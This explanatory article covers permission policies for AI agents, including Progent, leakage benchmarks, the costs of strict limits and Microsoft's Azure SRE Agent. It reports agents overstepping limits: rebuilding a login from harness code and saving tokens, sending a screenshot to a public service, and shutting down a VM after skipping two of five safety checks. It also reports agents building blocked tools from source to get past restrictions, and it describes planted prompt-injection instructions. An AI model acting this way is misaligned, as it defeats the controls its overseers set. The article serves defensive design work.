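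A company's administrators can set rules that its developers can't override. NVIDIA's red team recommends an absolute ban on access to critical files, free use of the project folder except for configuration files, a few specific exceptions (such as reading one SSH key), and an approval prompt for everything else. But administrators rarely know what each task needs, so beyond the absolute bans they have to either grant more access than most tasks require or handle a stream of requests for exceptions.

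Developers know the tools better but make mistakes. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a developer's settings against general security rules using a *solver*, a program that works out whether any case could satisfy a set of logical conditions. If a developer lets the agent run downloaded scripts directly, the solver reports a conflict with the rule that such scripts must run in a separate sandbox. The solver can't detect that a rule is missing because nobody thought to write it.

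Users know the purpose of a task, but an instruction like "clean up old records" is too vague to serve as a policy, and users approve nearly every permission request. Plain-language rules are quick to write. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks prompts for sensitive data before they reach a coding agent's model. Refining its policy took about 15 minutes and 10 lines of text, and the filter wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. However, a language model interprets the rules, and the paper leaves testing against attackers to future work.

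A model can also turn plain language into fixed rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one to draft Cedar rules from an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and the company's policy documents. It then uses a critic to find faults in the draft. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones, which is an advantage because people skip tedious clauses.

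### Progent's policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write a new policy for every task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. After a few steps, the policy looks roughly like this:

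```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject == "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

The model writes the first version of the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before reading any outside text. That version allows only the search for Alice's email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model proposes restricting messages to that recipient.

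Progent treats these two updates differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver checks whether a policy change is an expansion by looking for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. Restricting the Slack recipient passes this check, but adding tools requires approval from a person or from a rule written in advance. If one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose adding `send_email`, but the solver will identify the proposal as an expansion.

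Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones.

In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come more from the model's skill at writing rules than from the solver. The first policy, with no updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. That is a manageable number of prompts, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness.

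Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. If a user installs it as a proxy, it also misses calls from the agent's built-in tools, because those calls don't go through the proxy.

### What model-written rules leave open

A low attack success rate can make a permissive policy look strict. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the harmful call, so the policy isn't tested. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generated thousands of calls that AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks didn't need and recorded which ones each defence would allow.

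They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. Their measure of leakage is

leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls tested

An allowlist of the tools each task needs, with no limits on arguments, had 35.5% leakage. Progent had 10.3% when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its rules. CaMeL, AC4A (in which a model writes one policy per task) and Permission Assistant (in which a model judges each call) had between 8% and 11%. The margins of error overlap too much to rank these four. Claude Code's auto mode had 30.1% leakage, but it is designed to block destructive or out-of-scope actions rather than everything a task doesn't need.

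In one banking task that illustrates leakage, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing order to 1,200. Progent's policy allowed that amount, but also 0, 0.01 and 12,000. AC4A's policy allowed all four amounts when Sonnet 5 wrote it and refused all four, including the correct one, when the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote it.

A model may also write different rules from the same input, even though a policy engine applies a given policy the same way every time. When Sharma and colleagues ran AC4A three times with the same model and input, its leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%.

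For comparison, an allowlist of exact arguments taken from the benchmark's own solutions had a leakage of 0.2% and let through 91% of the calls the tasks needed. So tight rules don't have to break most tasks, but they are difficult to write before anyone knows the solution.

### A check outside the model

A planted instruction that fools an agent may also fool the model that updates its policy, especially if both read the same text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent's update step to loosen the rules. The solver is a good defense because it compares sets of permitted calls and doesn't follow instructions in an email. But it helps only if the approver rejects bad expansions, so automatic approval removes the guarantee.

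The solver doesn't show that the first policy was right, either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same criticism of systems that translate plain language into rules with a single unchecked model call. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts and revises the policies, but the system deploys them only after a solver has found no way for them to violate a set of fixed security conditions. Because the check happens before deployment, it doesn't slow the agent down.

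In the staging task, a solver could prove that a drafted policy never allows a deletion on the production server, but not that the cut-off date matches what the developer meant by "old". Somebody still has to write the fixed conditions and check the parts that depend on intent.

According to Help Net Security, AWS's Marc Brooker says that leading coding agents already write Dogwood policies well, and AWS supplies a skill to help them. Having agents draft policies is sensible, but an agent shouldn't be able to activate the policy it will work under.

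### What the limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measures how ordinary company restrictions affect coding agents. It tests 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. Under the strictest policy, the agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only 205 approved internet domains.

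Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by only 21%. Excluding seven tasks that were impossible under the policy, completion rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

When the policy blocked them, the agents rarely gave up and instead tried other routes until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded just as often under the policy, but its median cost nearly tripled. Most of the extra money went to workarounds, such as building blocked tools from source code. The agents discovered restrictions only through the errors they caused, so telling them the rules in advance might avoid some of this waste.

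Removing administrator rights accounted for most of the drop in task success. On the 82 possible tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% with that change alone, and to 65.1% with the file and network limits added. However, an allowlist of 205 domains is generous, and Davidovich and colleagues measured the policy's effect on task success but not how many attacks it would stop.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed. On the 32 tasks that were still possible but where that solution no longer worked, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could find many of the conflicts before deploying an agent by running its existing scripts under the proposed policy.

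The table puts these results beside other measurements. A range for tasks lost covers either different agents or different models making the security decisions.

| Control | Tasks lost | Added time, tokens or money | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict operating-system policy (Davidovich and colleagues) | 7.1 to 18.3 points | 16% to 167% more money per task | 12 coding agents, 89 command-line tasks |
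| Progent (Sharma and colleagues) | 0 to 5.2 points | – | 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks |
| Permission Assistant (Sharma and colleagues) | 11.3 to 15.5 points | – | The same 97 tasks |
| AC4A (Sharma and colleagues) | 35.1 to 46.4 points | – | The same 97 tasks |
| Claude Code auto mode (Sharma and colleagues) | 3.4 points | – | The same 97 tasks |
| CaMeL (Sharma and colleagues; tokens from CaMeL's developers) | 4.1 to 21.6 points | 2.8 times the tokens | The same 97 tasks; the developers' own test for tokens |
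| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | About 34 points | – | AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o |
| AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel) | No clear loss | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task | 85 software bugs, about 60 seconds each without it |
| ActPlane (Zheng and colleagues) | – | 1.9% more time | Replayed agent work |
| gVisor (*Caging the Agents*) | – | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection | Healthcare agents |
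| Firecracker (Agache and colleagues) | – | Under 125 milliseconds per start | Short programs on AWS servers |

These figures can't be used to rank the controls, because a lost point means a failed programming job on Terminal-Bench but might mean an unsent Slack message on AgentDojo. Results for the same control can also differ widely between tests. CaMeL completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in Sharma and colleagues' test with Sonnet 5, but fewer than half as many in *SecureClaw*'s adapted run. The delays aren't comparable either, because one is per connection, another per start and a third per task.

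Even so, controls that don't call another model mostly add little delay. Lost tasks and expensive workarounds are more serious problems, and they depend heavily on the rules.

### Microsoft's year in production

After a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems, Microsoft argues that "restriction is only half the answer". The other half is making more actions safe enough for the agent to take alone, because people who must approve every meaningful action are still operating the system themselves.

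Four incidents shaped this view, and none involved an attacker:

- When the agent's GitHub token expired, it read its own harness's code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
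- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case that had been safe.

Microsoft moved the agent's code and tools into a microVM, kept the harness outside and blocked outgoing connections by default. Programs in the microVM now receive a stand-in for each credential. Each stand-in works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. These changes directly address the first two incidents. For the third, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

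The fourth is harder because the agent had permission to shut the machine down. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft is right that no policy can sort such actions from the command alone, but a rule about earlier actions, like those in Dogwood, could have required all five checks to finish first. A fixed rule seems better than a score whenever somebody can list the necessary checks.

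Microsoft's current practice is more cautious than what it argues for. The agent can read without approval, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. The year's experience is therefore good evidence for letting an agent investigate alone, but much weaker evidence for letting it change production alone. Microsoft also admits finding further gaps, including an action that was blocked in one channel but that the agent could still take through another.

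### Agents on a laptop and agents as a service

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for deploying applications, argues that sandboxes matter mainly for local agents. A developer's agent may have a shell, personal credentials and access to the whole disk, whereas a shared agent usually has a narrow job and acts through a few tools, which are ordinary web services. The shared agent's model only turns text into text, so a sandbox would have little to contain, and the company running the agent can protect the tools with its existing logins and permissions.

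This argument is convincing for an agent whose only tool is something like `delete_records`. If the database service checks that the user may delete those rows, a sandbox around the model adds very little. The argument fails once the agent can run code it has written. OpenAI's guidance, quoted by Octopus Deploy, recommends a sandbox for agents that handle files, run commands or install packages. A shared agent of this kind may need a stronger boundary than a local agent does, because an escape could expose other customers' data.

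Azure SRE Agent is a shared agent that runs code, and Microsoft gives it both kinds of protection. Before the model starts work, the caller's role determines which tools, credentials and memories are available. Readers can only observe; users can chat with the agent but can't change its shared behaviour; operators can manage shared settings; and administrators can approve high-privilege actions.

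Limits on the agent's memory are easy to overlook, but without them a user with few rights could teach the agent a habit that it later follows in an administrator's session. A microVM wouldn't prevent that, since the agent would be using its memory as intended.

### Approvals that outlive their purpose

Many tools let the user approve an action once and allow it from then on. NVIDIA objects that attackers can later exploit a legitimate approval. A developer might let the agent edit `~/.zshrc`, a script that runs when she opens a terminal, to add a harmless setting. If the tool saves her approval, a planted instruction could later make the agent add malicious code to the same file without asking her again. NVIDIA wants fresh approval every time an action would break the sandbox's normal limits. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* gives the same advice with the same example.

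The drawback of requiring fresh approval for every action is more prompts, and so more approval fatigue. NVIDIA suggests allowing routine work in advance and reserving prompts for unusual cases. That works if the advance rules are good. If they aren't, the developer may just learn to approve requests faster.

A temporary grant is a reasonable compromise. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which ends a permission when the part of the task that needed it is finished. In the paper's example, an agent adding a timeout setting to one file needs to change a second file to match. PORTICO grants access to the second file, lets the agent read and edit it freely, and withdraws access once the tests pass.

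Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. When the agent tried to reuse a permission afterwards, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other system allowed all 10. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it shows that withdrawal works and needn't interfere with the task, but not how often agents misuse old permissions. Someone has to specify in advance which permissions the agent may request and what event ends each one.

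### Data that would settle the argument

Benchmarks can measure the burden a new rule imposes, but not what happens to the rule after six months of complaints. Microsoft's account covers a full year but omits how many tasks the agent handled, how much time it saved and how many approval requests people refused. Anthropic's figures show that many users had loosened their rules, but not whether those users suffered more damage.

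A company could learn much more by randomly assigning similar teams to tight or loose rules and tracking the teams for several months. It would need to record completed work, harmful actions, near misses, wrongful refusals, delays at the gateway, and the hours people spent writing rules and answering prompts, and to keep every version of the rules. If the teams with tight rules finished as much work with less supervision and fewer incidents, and their rules were still tight at the end, the advocates would have a strong case. If those teams had gradually loosened their rules until nearly everything was allowed, the critics would be right even if no incident had happened yet.
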